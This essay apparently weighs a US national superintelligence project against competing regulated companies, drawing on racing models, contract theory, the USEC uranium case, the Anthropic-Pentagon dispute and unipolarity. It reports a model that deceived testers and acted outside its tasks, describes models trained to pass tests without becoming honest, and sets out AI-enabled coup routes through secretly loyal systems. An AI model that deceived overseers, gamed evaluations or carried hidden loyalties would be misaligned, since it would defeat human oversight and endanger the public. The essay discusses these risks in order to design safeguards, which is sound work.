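Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning, rather than losing to an equally careful competitor, is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en).

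When all developers know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose enmity is 0.5, meaning that a developer values a rival's success half as much as its own, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives it a 40 percent chance of success, without being overtaken. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to drop to 0.2, and would then have a 20 percent chance of a success worth 1. Letting the leader win gives the runner-up a 40 percent chance of a success worth 0.5, which is just as good, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would try to overtake.

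The paper gives a formula for the risk of disaster under each assumption about what teams know. For the values used here, the formulas are:

- nobody's capability: **1 − µ/(en)**
- only their own: **1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))**
- everyone's: **1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ)**

With µ = 1, they produce these risks:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
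|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The comparisons are more useful than the percentages, which are not forecasts because nobody knows the right value of µ or e for AI. Two teams are safer than five in every row, and less hostile teams are safer too. Removing a rival great power probably means fewer teams and less hostility, since American executives presumably mind losing to each other less than Washington would mind losing to Beijing.

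Fewer teams are not always safer, however. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. This is because only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

In the model, regulation can make development as safe as a national project would. A single team has nobody to beat, so it chooses complete safety and the risk is zero. With several teams, the most capable one wins under all three assumptions about knowledge, so cutting corners makes the AI more dangerous without changing who builds it. If the government forced every team to choose complete safety, the same team would win and the risk would again be zero. A weaker rule would also help. If no team could choose a safety level below 0.9, the risk could not exceed 10 percent.

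The model supports merging the companies only if officials can't see how careful each company is, or can't make it more careful. It also assumes that safety's only drawback for a team is lost speed. In practice, a company also saves money by testing less, and a government laboratory might hurry to please a president before an election.

### What a merger leaves in place

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in their analysis for Forethought, argue that merging the companies might reduce racing less than it seems. Teams inside one project could still race each other, competing for computing power, promotion and credit, and their leaders might be the same people who ran the separate companies. Governments sometimes encourage this kind of rivalry. In 1952 the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, partly to compete with Los Alamos.

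The alternative to merging AI projects is regulated competition, which is better than an uncontrolled race. Hadshar and Davidson think it is "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of competition between Western projects, though they say they could be wrong because good regulation is hard in such a young field. Regulation should be easier without a rival, because companies could no longer argue that every safety rule helps China.

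Competition can also make companies safer. It gives them a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. If customers want safer AI and can recognise it, companies will try to supply it. A merged project would have none of these incentives.

Whether merging AI projects into one is worthwhile depends partly on how dangerous AI is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many other researchers do, and they prefer several projects mainly because of the danger of concentrated power. Someone who thought the chance of catastrophe was 50 percent might accept a merger even if it reduced racing only modestly.

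A public project with no competitor can also be reckless. In January 1986 engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching *Challenger* in unusually cold weather, because they feared that rubber seals would fail. NASA managers challenged the advice, the company's managers reversed it, and seven astronauts died. No other organisation was about to launch a shuttle first, but NASA had promised a busy schedule and had already postponed this flight several times.

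In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of losing control of AI as "High" under both an American national project and lightly regulated companies. They rate it "Low" only if countries build the means to halt dangerous development and then use them. These are the judgments of two researchers at an institute that favours a halt, and the national project they assess is racing other countries. Without that race, the project might be rated safer, but so might the companies, because regulators would have more time.

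### What no rule can specify

Regulators can enforce only what they can describe. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private company to do so. If a contract could cover everything that might happen, the choice wouldn't matter, because the government could demand the same results from either. But real contracts can't cover everything, and whoever owns the service decides what to do in the cases they leave out. The paper treats regulation as another kind of incomplete contract, so the same argument applies to it.

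In their model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or into improving quality. A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, keeps all the savings and ignores the damage to quality. The owner has to negotiate with the government to be paid for an improvement, and gets half of what the improvement is worth.

A public manager needs the government's approval to cut costs or improve quality, so the government can weigh the savings from a cut against the damage to quality. But public managers get less reward for a good idea, because the government can replace them and still use much of it. Private ownership therefore leads to too much cost-cutting, while public ownership leads to too little effort to cut costs or improve quality.

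Here is an example, with all amounts in millions of dollars. Suppose that effort worth e saves 20√e, and that effort worth i raises quality by 20√i. The public manager gets a fifth of the net value of any change. To earn the most, the private owner puts 100 into cutting costs, which saves 200, and 25 into quality, which raises it by 100. The public manager puts only 4 into quality, which raises it by 40, and puts very little into cutting costs. After subtracting damage and effort, society gains or loses these amounts:

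| | Private owner | Public manager |
|---|---|---|
| Quality improvements | 75 | 36 |
| Cost cuts, if each dollar saved does 10 cents of damage | 80 | 29 |
| Total with 10 cents of damage | 155 | 65 |
| Cost cuts, if each dollar saved does 90 cents of damage | −80 | 0.4 |
| Total with 90 cents of damage | −5 | 36 |

With these numbers, public ownership becomes better when each dollar saved does more than about 68 cents of damage.

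Superintelligence resembles the 90-cent case, and may be much worse. A company that skips a month of testing saves a month's costs, but losing control of the system could do more damage than the company is worth. Hart and colleagues leave out cases in which the damage exceeds the savings. By the same logic, though, a government might then have to pay the owner not to take a dangerous shortcut, which would give the owner a reason to look for more shortcuts.

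In the model, high damage makes public ownership clearly better only if quality improvements also matter little, or if public managers have nearly as much reason to make them as private owners do. Neither condition obviously holds for AI. Much of the safety will have to come from new ideas, because nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. A public laboratory that used existing methods carefully but was slow to find new ones could therefore be more dangerous than a company.

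Hart and colleagues think private companies should generally make weapons, because the government can specify how a weapon must perform and test whether it does. Officials can't yet do that for superintelligence. They can require a company to run certain tests, but a model that behaves well in all of them may still behave badly afterwards.

Customers could fill some of the gaps. The paper's case for competition is stronger for schools, because parents can judge them. It is weaker for hospitals, because patients often can't tell whether a hospital has saved money on their care. AI buyers are more like patients, because a model that is good at deceiving people looks much like an honest one. Also, most of the people a disaster would harm are not the company's customers.

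Regulators may also fail to enforce existing rules. The paper describes a private detention centre in New Jersey that held immigrants for the federal government. ESMOR, the company running it, hired people who had guarded warehouses and gave them less training than its contract required. It told them not to share information with the federal officials working in the building, and it encouraged the government to move an official who had complained. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The government could have done more to enforce the contract before the riot, but hadn't.

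An owner can act without proving that anybody has broken a rule. Hart and colleagues illustrate this with nuclear weapons. A government that suspects a general of treason can fire him at once. If a company owned the weapons, the government would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might come too late. This is probably the best safety argument for public ownership of superintelligence, because the first sign of danger could be an odd test result that no rule covers.

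Congress could let a regulator, like an owner, stop a training run for a few months on suspicion alone, and could make the company show that it is safe to continue. American courts usually expect agencies to give reasons and evidence for what they do, so the law would have to be unusually broad. Without a rival great power, an unnecessary pause would do fairly little harm. But a regulator can only forbid things, while an owner can also order half the laboratory's researchers to find out what caused an odd result, if that is the best response.

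### The company that bought Russia's bomb uranium

In the 1990s, when the United States had no peer competitor, its government sold the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which had an important security task, to private investors. USEC enriched uranium for nuclear power stations. Congress created it in 1992 as a government-owned company to make the business more commercial before selling it.

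In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian weapons over 20 years, enough for more than 20,000 new ones. Russia would dilute the uranium into reactor fuel, which USEC would buy and resell to power companies. The US government wanted to keep the uranium away from terrorists and hostile states. But every shipment replaced fuel that USEC's own plants could have made.

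The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, opposed the sale of USEC because he expected a profit-making company to avoid importing Russian uranium. The council then discovered that USEC had already refused an offer to buy a substantial amount of it, which delayed the sale. But the government still owned USEC at the time of the refusal, so public ownership had not made its managers put security first.

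Thomas Neff, the physicist who first proposed the uranium deal, gives a critic's account of the sale in the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security*. To make USEC more valuable to investors, officials gave it large amounts of uranium from government stocks. USEC then announced that it would sell more than 60 million pounds of uranium by mid-2005, while Russia was trying to sell uranium from the deal. Analysts cut their price forecasts by up to 40 percent. Three Western companies about to buy Russia's uranium wanted new terms.

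Neff had warned national security officials in May 1998, but Treasury and White House officials who wanted the sale overruled them. Investors took over in July. In September Boris Yeltsin told Clinton he was about to end the deal, but Clinton persuaded him not to. Congress then provided $325 million to buy some of the uranium Russia had been unable to sell.

A year later USEC threatened to stop managing the purchase unless the government paid it $200 million. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), a review by Congress's auditors, found that USEC was still making a profit on the Russian fuel, though less than it had expected. The energy secretary told the company that its true need might be "much lower, or zero". That year USEC was spending $100 million on dividends and another $100 million on buying back its shares, according to the Arms Control Association's *After Stumble, 'HEU Deal'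 Back on Track*. The government refused to pay and threatened to negotiate with other companies, and USEC backed down.

That threat might not have worked if USEC had defied it. A presidential order had required the committee overseeing USEC to establish a procedure for replacing the company, but GAO found that the committee had none. Replacing the only company able to run a superintelligent system would be far harder than replacing a fuel trader.

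The officials whom GAO interviewed thought USEC had done its job satisfactorily. It accepted shipments and paid for them on time. Deliveries stopped five times between 1995 and 2000, three times because Russia couldn't sell its natural uranium, once because of a Swiss company's legal claim against Russia, and once because of faulty shipping cylinders. The Arms Control Association counted the shortage of containers as an example of USEC undermining the deal, but GAO described a defect that the manufacturer had to correct, which seems to reflect less badly on USEC.

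In reply to Neff's later criticism, the Arms Control Association's *A Response to Thomas Neff’s ‘Decision Time for the HEU Deal’* insisted that the company's interests and the country's were "aligned—not in conflict". The deal did reach its target, removing all 500 tonnes from Russian weapons by 2013, according to an interview by the Columbia Climate School (2026).

USEC's record shows that a profit-making company may try to charge extra for a security duty it has already accepted. It is weaker evidence that such a company will abandon the duty. It also gives little support to public ownership, because USEC was still government-owned when it refused the Russian offer and received the government's uranium. Officials had told its managers to run it like a business. A national AI project that Congress expected to pay for itself might have similar problems.

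The lack of a peer competitor may have made officials less careful. Neff suspected that some thought Russia, having lost the Cold War, would have to accept whatever terms it got. A government without a rival has more time to work on safety, but it may also neglect security more easily for a profitable sale.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

No government runs a project at the frontier of AI, so nobody can compare a public laboratory's safety record with a company's. The available evidence is about companies, which in 2026 were competing with each other and with China.

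In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision and cited safety. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and had done things outside its assigned tasks.

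OpenAI's decision shows that a private company can give up a product for safety reasons in the middle of a race, which the simplest racing model would not predict. But the decision may have cost OpenAI less than it seems. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it already had a new model to sell. Customers also don't want an agent that lies to them and opens apps without permission, so safety and profit favored roughly the same choice. A harder test would be a model that served its customers perfectly but was dangerous to everyone else.

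OpenAI ran these tests and judged the results itself. Another company might have released a model with the same faults, and one reckless company could be enough for a disaster. If the government had owned OpenAI, officials could have seen the results and decided whether to release the model. A regulator could do the same if the law required companies to hand over their results and wait for permission before releasing a model.

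A regulator could also limit how often a model may deceive its testers or go beyond its assigned tasks. This would be useful for today's products and would not require public ownership. But companies might then train their models to pass the tests without making them more honest elsewhere. Inspectors could respond with secret tests that change often, and with no foreign rival to race, they could delay a release until they were satisfied.

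### Who would inspect a government laboratory

A public project would need many of the same rules. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should centralise development, but proposes ways to make a centralised project less dangerous. Technical staff would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased effective computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. Both staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the project would have to make a positive case that going ahead was safe.

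Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse a new training run. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate its risks. Anyone with a safety concern could raise it through a dissent channel, which would have to resolve the complaint as well as record it. A representative could argue the case so that the person stayed anonymous.

For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying an American intelligence system called CRITIC. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

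Almost all of these measures could also apply to private companies. The government could put its own inspectors on the dissent channel, and a licensing body could do the board's job. Officials running a public project wouldn't have to argue with a company about trade secrets or its shareholders' losses, and they could move researchers and computing power to safety work without paying compensation. But Congress would have to create a board that can say no whether the project is public or private.

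Safety regulators might find it harder to be independent under public ownership. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the American nuclear weapons programme from 1946, and from 1954 it both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained that it was too close to the industry it regulated, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave civilian safety to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The new regulator had no authority over the weapons plants. At one of them, Hanford in Washington state, the government had released radioactive material into the air and the Columbia River for decades, and it kept much of the record secret until 1986.

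A company that ignores a regulator risks fines, lawsuits and the loss of its licence. A fine on a government laboratory only moves money from one part of the government to another, and the president could control both the laboratory and the board that inspects it. The board would therefore need members whom the president couldn't easily dismiss, and the right to take its objections to Congress and the courts.

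## Whether a government or a company is likelier to abuse the power

A president who controlled both a national project and its inspectors might use superintelligence to ignore Congress, jail opponents or cancel an election. The head of a company with a large enough lead might use it to overpower the state. Either would end constitutional government, so the choice between public and private development depends partly on which is more likely.

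Elected leaders have often taken powers that their constitutions denied them. In April 1992 Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, closed the country's Congress and purged its courts with the army's help. Companies have rarely seized power from their own governments. The British East India Company conquered much of India with an army that was at times twice the size of Britain's, but Parliament gradually tightened its control over the company and took its territory in 1858. This history is only weak evidence that a government is likelier to abuse the power, because no company has ever had the means to defeat a modern state.

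### How a single project concentrates power

In an analysis for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson compare one Western project with several, whoever owns them. Merging the projects would concentrate power partly by removing competitors, who have the technical skill to notice wrongdoing and a good reason to expose it. Competing companies also have to convince customers that their systems serve users, not just the companies that built them.

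The public would probably also have weaker AI, because a project without competitors has less reason to sell its best systems. People outside the project would then be less able to resist it, and Patel expects citizens to lose bargaining power as well.

A single project would be closer to the president than each of several projects would be. Hadshar and Davidson expect any AGI project to work closely with the government, but officials have limited time and "there's only one President". A president can't follow five laboratories closely but could call the head of one every day. The project would gain some of the government's other resources, and the project and the government would no longer be independent of each other.

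A private monopoly would remove competitors and reduce public access just as much as a government one. A national project is clearly worse only in being closer to the president. So this analysis gives a strong reason to prefer several companies to a national project, but a much weaker reason to prefer one dominant company to one.

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively call centralising "probably net bad" because of the danger of concentrated power. They acknowledge that power might become very concentrated even with several projects, or that somebody might design limits that a single project could not escape. They are firmer in rejecting confidence in the opposite view: "If you are very confident that centralizing would be good — you shouldn't be."

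They also think the quality of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. For example, a national project that answered to Congress could be safer than three unaccountable companies.

A hard question about centralising the development of superintelligence is whether to accept a greater risk of American dictatorship for a better chance of beating China. Without a rival, that trade-off disappears, and a supporter of centralising would have to justify the extra risk by arguing that centralising makes accidents or theft less likely.

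### Seizing power without many helpers

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. The defence minister and the head of the KGB were among the plotters, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could give a very small group three ways to seize power without persuading people like those officers.

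**Open loyalty to a leader.** A president could replace soldiers, police and officials with AI systems that obey only the president, and might not need to replace all of them. The online summary of *AI-enabled coups* notes that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions, because those troops could keep the rest of the armed forces from intervening.

State control makes it much easier to seize power with a robot army. The president already commands the armed forces and could present replacing soldiers with robots as ordinary modernisation, while a chief executive who built a robot army would attract attention. In his interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner proposes programming AI systems to follow the constitution, just as generals must refuse unlawful orders. That could work if somebody independent of the president checked the training. But in a national project, the president might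 command both the laboratory that trained the robot soldiers and the army that used them.

Someone who controls a system's training could make it secretly loyal to them, so that it passes every test but later obeys hidden instructions. The armed forces might install it, believing it was loyal to the state. If the system helped train its successors, it could make them secretly loyal to the same person.

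Building a secret loyalty into AI is the most plausible route to seizing power for a chief executive, who has no army but may supply the software that runs one. Government inspectors inside the company would make this harder. A national project would give officials a better view of the training, but Hadshar and Davidson think a single project could probably hide a secret loyalty more easily, because fewer independent experts could find it. The best protection would be several companies that tested each other's systems. The armed forces could also buy from more than one of them, so that no single corrupted model controlled every weapon.

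**Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the strongest system to themselves and use it to hack, design weapons, spread propaganda or find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. Such access would also make the other routes easier. A president could ask the system how to bring loyal AI into the army, and a chief executive could use it to hide an AI's secret loyalty from other experts.

The risk of abuse probably depends more on how far insiders' AI systems are ahead of everyone else's than on who owns the project. Companies already keep models stronger than the ones they sell, so a small group inside a company could have access to better models than the public has without breaking any law. A national project would widen this gap unless Congress, the courts and outside researchers could also use its best systems.

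A president would need less help from AI to abuse power than a chief executive would, so the danger from a president could arrive earlier, with less capable systems. A president already has soldiers, police, prisons and legal authority, and mainly lacks people willing to misuse them, while a chief executive would need AI to supply nearly all of this.

Davidson estimates about a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. The figure is a judgement, and it combines coups by presidents and executives.

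### Two centuries of American checks

Aschenbrenner trusts the Constitution's two centuries of checks and balances over OpenAI's board, which failed its first test. He told Patel that those checks had held even though the US military could kill every civilian in the country.

Even without AI, America's 237 years without a dictatorship are less reassuring than they sound. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates how likely an event is solely from how often it has happened before, gives about an 11 percent chance of a dictatorship in the next 30 years. The rule ignores everything else people know about American politics, so the figure isn't a reliable forecast, but it shows that a long run of success is compatible with a risk most people would find alarming. A single failure at OpenAI is even weaker evidence about companies in general.

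Patel replied that the American checks had "almost broken a bunch of times", and that eighty years without a nuclear war don't show that nuclear weapons are safe. He added that a takeover is harder without superintelligence because many Americans own rifles. He cited Vietnam and Afghanistan, where a much stronger army struggled against armed locals. Aschenbrenner said that the government could "nuke the whole country", and Patel agreed.

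But a dictator can't rule a country he has destroyed. To govern, he has to arrest particular judges, close particular newspapers and guard particular buildings, which has so far required many people to cooperate. Superintelligence could remove that requirement. Patel never quite put it this way, but this is the strongest reason to doubt that the old checks would survive.

Watergate shows both how officials can check a leader by refusing orders and how that check can fail. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the attorney general to fire the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead. The next official in line carried out the order, but the resignations caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office ten months later. An AI system trained to obey would have fired the prosecutor at once, with no resignations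 to alert the public.

In 2023, OpenAI's staff brought their chief executive back by threatening to resign. A similar threat could stop a chief executive who was planning something terrible, but a company whose researchers were mostly AI could ignore it.

Aschenbrenner is right that the Constitution has a better record than corporate boards. However, a company's chief executive also has to obey laws, courts and regulators, so the checks on a president should be compared with the combined checks of a board and the state. As long as the state remains stronger than the company, the chief executive faces more checks than a president does.

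### If the company and the state must both agree

Bostrom's open global investment model would keep the company and the government separate, so a dangerous step would need the consent of both. How much this helps depends on how easily either could act without the other.

Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that the president would seize power if able to, and the same chance for the chief executive, and that the two are unrelated. Call that chance p. Under the sole command of either, the risk is 4 percent. Now suppose each has a veto, and let e be the chance that a person who wants power gets past an unwilling partner's veto, by force, deception or finding another partner. The risk is then

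**p² + 2p(1 − p)e**

The first term covers the case in which both want to seize power and they cooperate. The second covers the cases in which only one wants to seize power and the other fails to stop it.

| Chance of getting past a veto (e) | Risk with two vetoes | Risk with one person in command |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 4% |
| 25% | 2.1% | 4% |
| 50% | 4% | 4% |
| 75% | 5.9% | 4% |

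If vetoes always hold, the risk falls by a factor of 25. If they fail half the time, two people with vetoes are as risky as one person in command, whatever the value of p. If they fail more often, two people are riskier than one, because either might try to abuse the power and the other can't reliably stop them.

The numbers are invented, but they show where the effort should go. Courts, Congress and a company's foreign shareholders can make it harder for a president to override the company's refusal, and inspectors make it harder for a chief executive to deceive the state. But a chief executive who depends on the president for contracts may cooperate without sharing the president's aims, and officials cannot veto a secret loyalty if they do not know it exists.

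### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 a company refused the government, and the government tried to punish it. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but insisted on keeping two, which prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do for surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without people.

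The Pentagon argued that its suppliers should not control military decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. A senior official, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to a restriction. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

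On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

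Amodei refused two days later. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said AI could undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Within days he formally labelled the company a supply chain risk under two laws. He never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

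Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing, and that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors cut all ties with the company. The law challenged in California concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The day after the formal decision, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin did accept that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

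The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government, and in April it refused to suspend the second label while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with the military "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one.

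According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a 2018 law covers the risk that any person might manipulate a product so that it stops working, and the majority held that the person's motives don't matter. Anthropic cannot switch off a model that the Pentagon is already running, but it decides how each new version behaves. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions that the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat.

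On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the California ruling bars the wider boycott and the government-wide ban.

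If Lin is right, officials used national security powers to punish a critic in a dispute over a contract. That is much less serious than a coup, but it is the kind of abuse that makes people hesitate to give a president sole command of superintelligence. Her ruling also shows that a court can still restrain the government, at least in part.

Anthropic could fight back because it was a separate company with its own money and lawyers. Scientists in a national project who objected to mass surveillance could resign or complain to Congress, but their laboratory could hardly sue the president. The dispute would also probably be secret, whereas in Anthropic's case a judge published the two sides' emails.

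But Anthropic's veto did little to stop the Pentagon from getting what it wanted elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department within hours of the break. In the formula, the government's chance of getting past one company's veto is high whenever several companies sell similar systems. A single dominant company could refuse more effectively, but it would also have the best chance of overpowering the state. The veto would work better if several companies refused the same uses, or if Congress banned those uses.

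Such a law would also answer a serious objection to Anthropic's position. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, who defends the company, describes the objection that a private business has no right to tell an elected government what it may do with military technology. Businesses are ordinarily free to refuse a sale, and the Pentagon could have ended the contract without punishing anyone. But the objection is much stronger if a company is the only source of a technology the state needs. Voters did not choose Amodei, and a different chief executive might have demanded something much worse than limits on surveillance.

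The Pentagon's fear of manipulation also deserves more attention than its treatment of Anthropic might suggest. A supplier that trains every new version of a military system could in principle give it a secret loyalty. According to Lin, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the military uses it. Testers might still miss a well-hidden instruction. But the government conceded in her court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If so, excluding one company does little to reduce the danger, and the remedy is to inspect every company's models more thoroughly.

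A government could also do far worse things with AI than surveillance. In *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI*, an essay prompted by this dispute, Patel ranks surveillance tenth among the frightening uses of state control. A government willing to punish a supplier over surveillance would presumably press harder for something it wanted more.

### Dictatorship with nobody outside to oppose it

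Without a rival great power, a president would have a weaker excuse for secrecy and emergency powers, but a conflict with a smaller enemy can also provide one. The "active military conflict" that influenced the judges in April was with Iran.

The United States also had no peer competitor in October 2001, when President George W. Bush, in response to terrorism, secretly authorised the interception of some Americans' international communications without warrants. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify that the programme was lawful, and he and the head of the FBI prepared to resign. Bush then changed parts of it, so officials who could refuse gave Americans more protection than the absence of a rival had. The public learned of the programme only in December 2005, the year Aschenbrenner chose as the height of American hegemony.

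A rival can also make a government behave better at home. In 1952 the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to rule against school segregation, partly because discrimination provided "grist for the Communist propaganda mills". But competition with the Soviet Union also gave the FBI an excuse to spy on Martin Luther King.

The absence of a rival great power would matter most after a takeover. Foreign powers have sometimes ended dictatorships, as the Allies did in Germany in 1945, and they can shelter opponents, publish banned news and arm a resistance. If the United States were the only great power and its president had sole command of superintelligence, no foreign government could do much to remove that president. The same would be true of a company's chief executive who had overpowered the American state.

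If the lack of a rival halved the chance of a dictatorship but made it last 400 years instead of 40, the expected number of years under dictatorship would be five times higher. These numbers are only an illustration, but a country without a rival should probably be more afraid of concentrated power, even if it has fewer excuses for concentrating it.

Safeguards would therefore have to work before anybody seized power. Congress could require the armed forces to buy AI from at least two independent suppliers, and could forbid the people who command a military system from also controlling its training. It could also keep human officers in positions where their refusal would stop an unlawful order. Each of these rules slows the army down, which is a disadvantage in a race, but a country that no rival can catch could accept the delay.

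## What American dominance changes for the rest of the world

About 96 percent of people live outside the United States and can't vote an American president out of office. If no other great power exists, no foreign government can protect them from a president who commands superintelligence. Americans have practical reasons to care, because frightened governments start wars and steal secrets, and any superintelligence project still needs equipment made by companies in a few foreign countries.

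Scholars have argued since 1990 about how other states behave when there is only one great power, a situation they call unipolarity. They also disagree about whether unipolarity still exists. The Cato Institute argues that it doesn't, partly because many American officials and experts doubt that the United States can meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at once. But if the United States had no rival, the debate about how other states behave would apply again, and superintelligence would add to American power.

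### One great power and the peace

The columnist Krauthammer (1990) wrote *The Unipolar Moment* while Iraqi troops occupied Kuwait. He expected the United States to be the only great power for decades, and thought this was good because "the alternative to unipolarity is chaos". In his view, order always depends on a strong state enforcing it, as Britain did with its navy in the nineteenth century. He worried most about "Weapon States", small hostile countries that could buy or build missiles and weapons of mass destruction. He wanted the United States to deny them the technology, disarm them if necessary, and build defences against the weapons that remained.

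A small state with a stolen AI model would resemble a Weapon State, so Krauthammer's argument seems to support a strong national project. But part of his description could also fit the American government running that project. He wrote that most Weapon States relied on oil income and so didn't need to bargain with their own societies. Patel fears that superintelligence would free an American government from that need too. Krauthammer assumed that the state enforcing the rules would continue to depend on its citizens.

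*The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) argues that a single great power makes the world both stable and peaceful. No other state can hope to defeat the leader, so none tries to replace it. The other major powers also have less reason to arm against each other, because the leader can settle a quarrel by taking a side. Wohlforth thought the main threat to this peace was that the United States might stop getting involved.

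Superintelligence would make the leading country even harder to challenge, but might also make it less interested in other countries' conflicts. Krauthammer described the United States as a trading nation that needed safe sea lanes and prosperous partners. A country whose machines made nearly everything it wanted would need both less. It might let India and Pakistan fight, or tell them what to do.

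### Wars against weaker states

Another political scientist, Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, agrees that great powers can't fight each other when there is only one. But he argues that unipolarity causes wars between the great power and weak states that refuse to go along with it. They happen roughly like this:

1. A weak state on bad terms with the leader can't be sure what the leader intends.
2. It has no other great power to ask for protection.
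3. It therefore tries to protect itself, ideally with nuclear weapons.
4. The leader sees this as a threat and demands that it stop.
5. Giving in would leave the weak state exposed for certain, while resisting might work, so it resists and the leader attacks.

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." He thought the war would not have happened if the Soviet Union had still been protecting Iraq.

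Monteiro supports the argument with figures on wars between states. The first three columns below are his, and the last follows from them.

| Period | Share of great powers' years spent at war | Wars involving a great power | Average time between such wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945, several great powers | 18% | 33 | 4 years |
| 1946–1989, two great powers | 16% | 3 | 15 years |
| 1990–2011, one great power | 59% | 4 | 5½ years |

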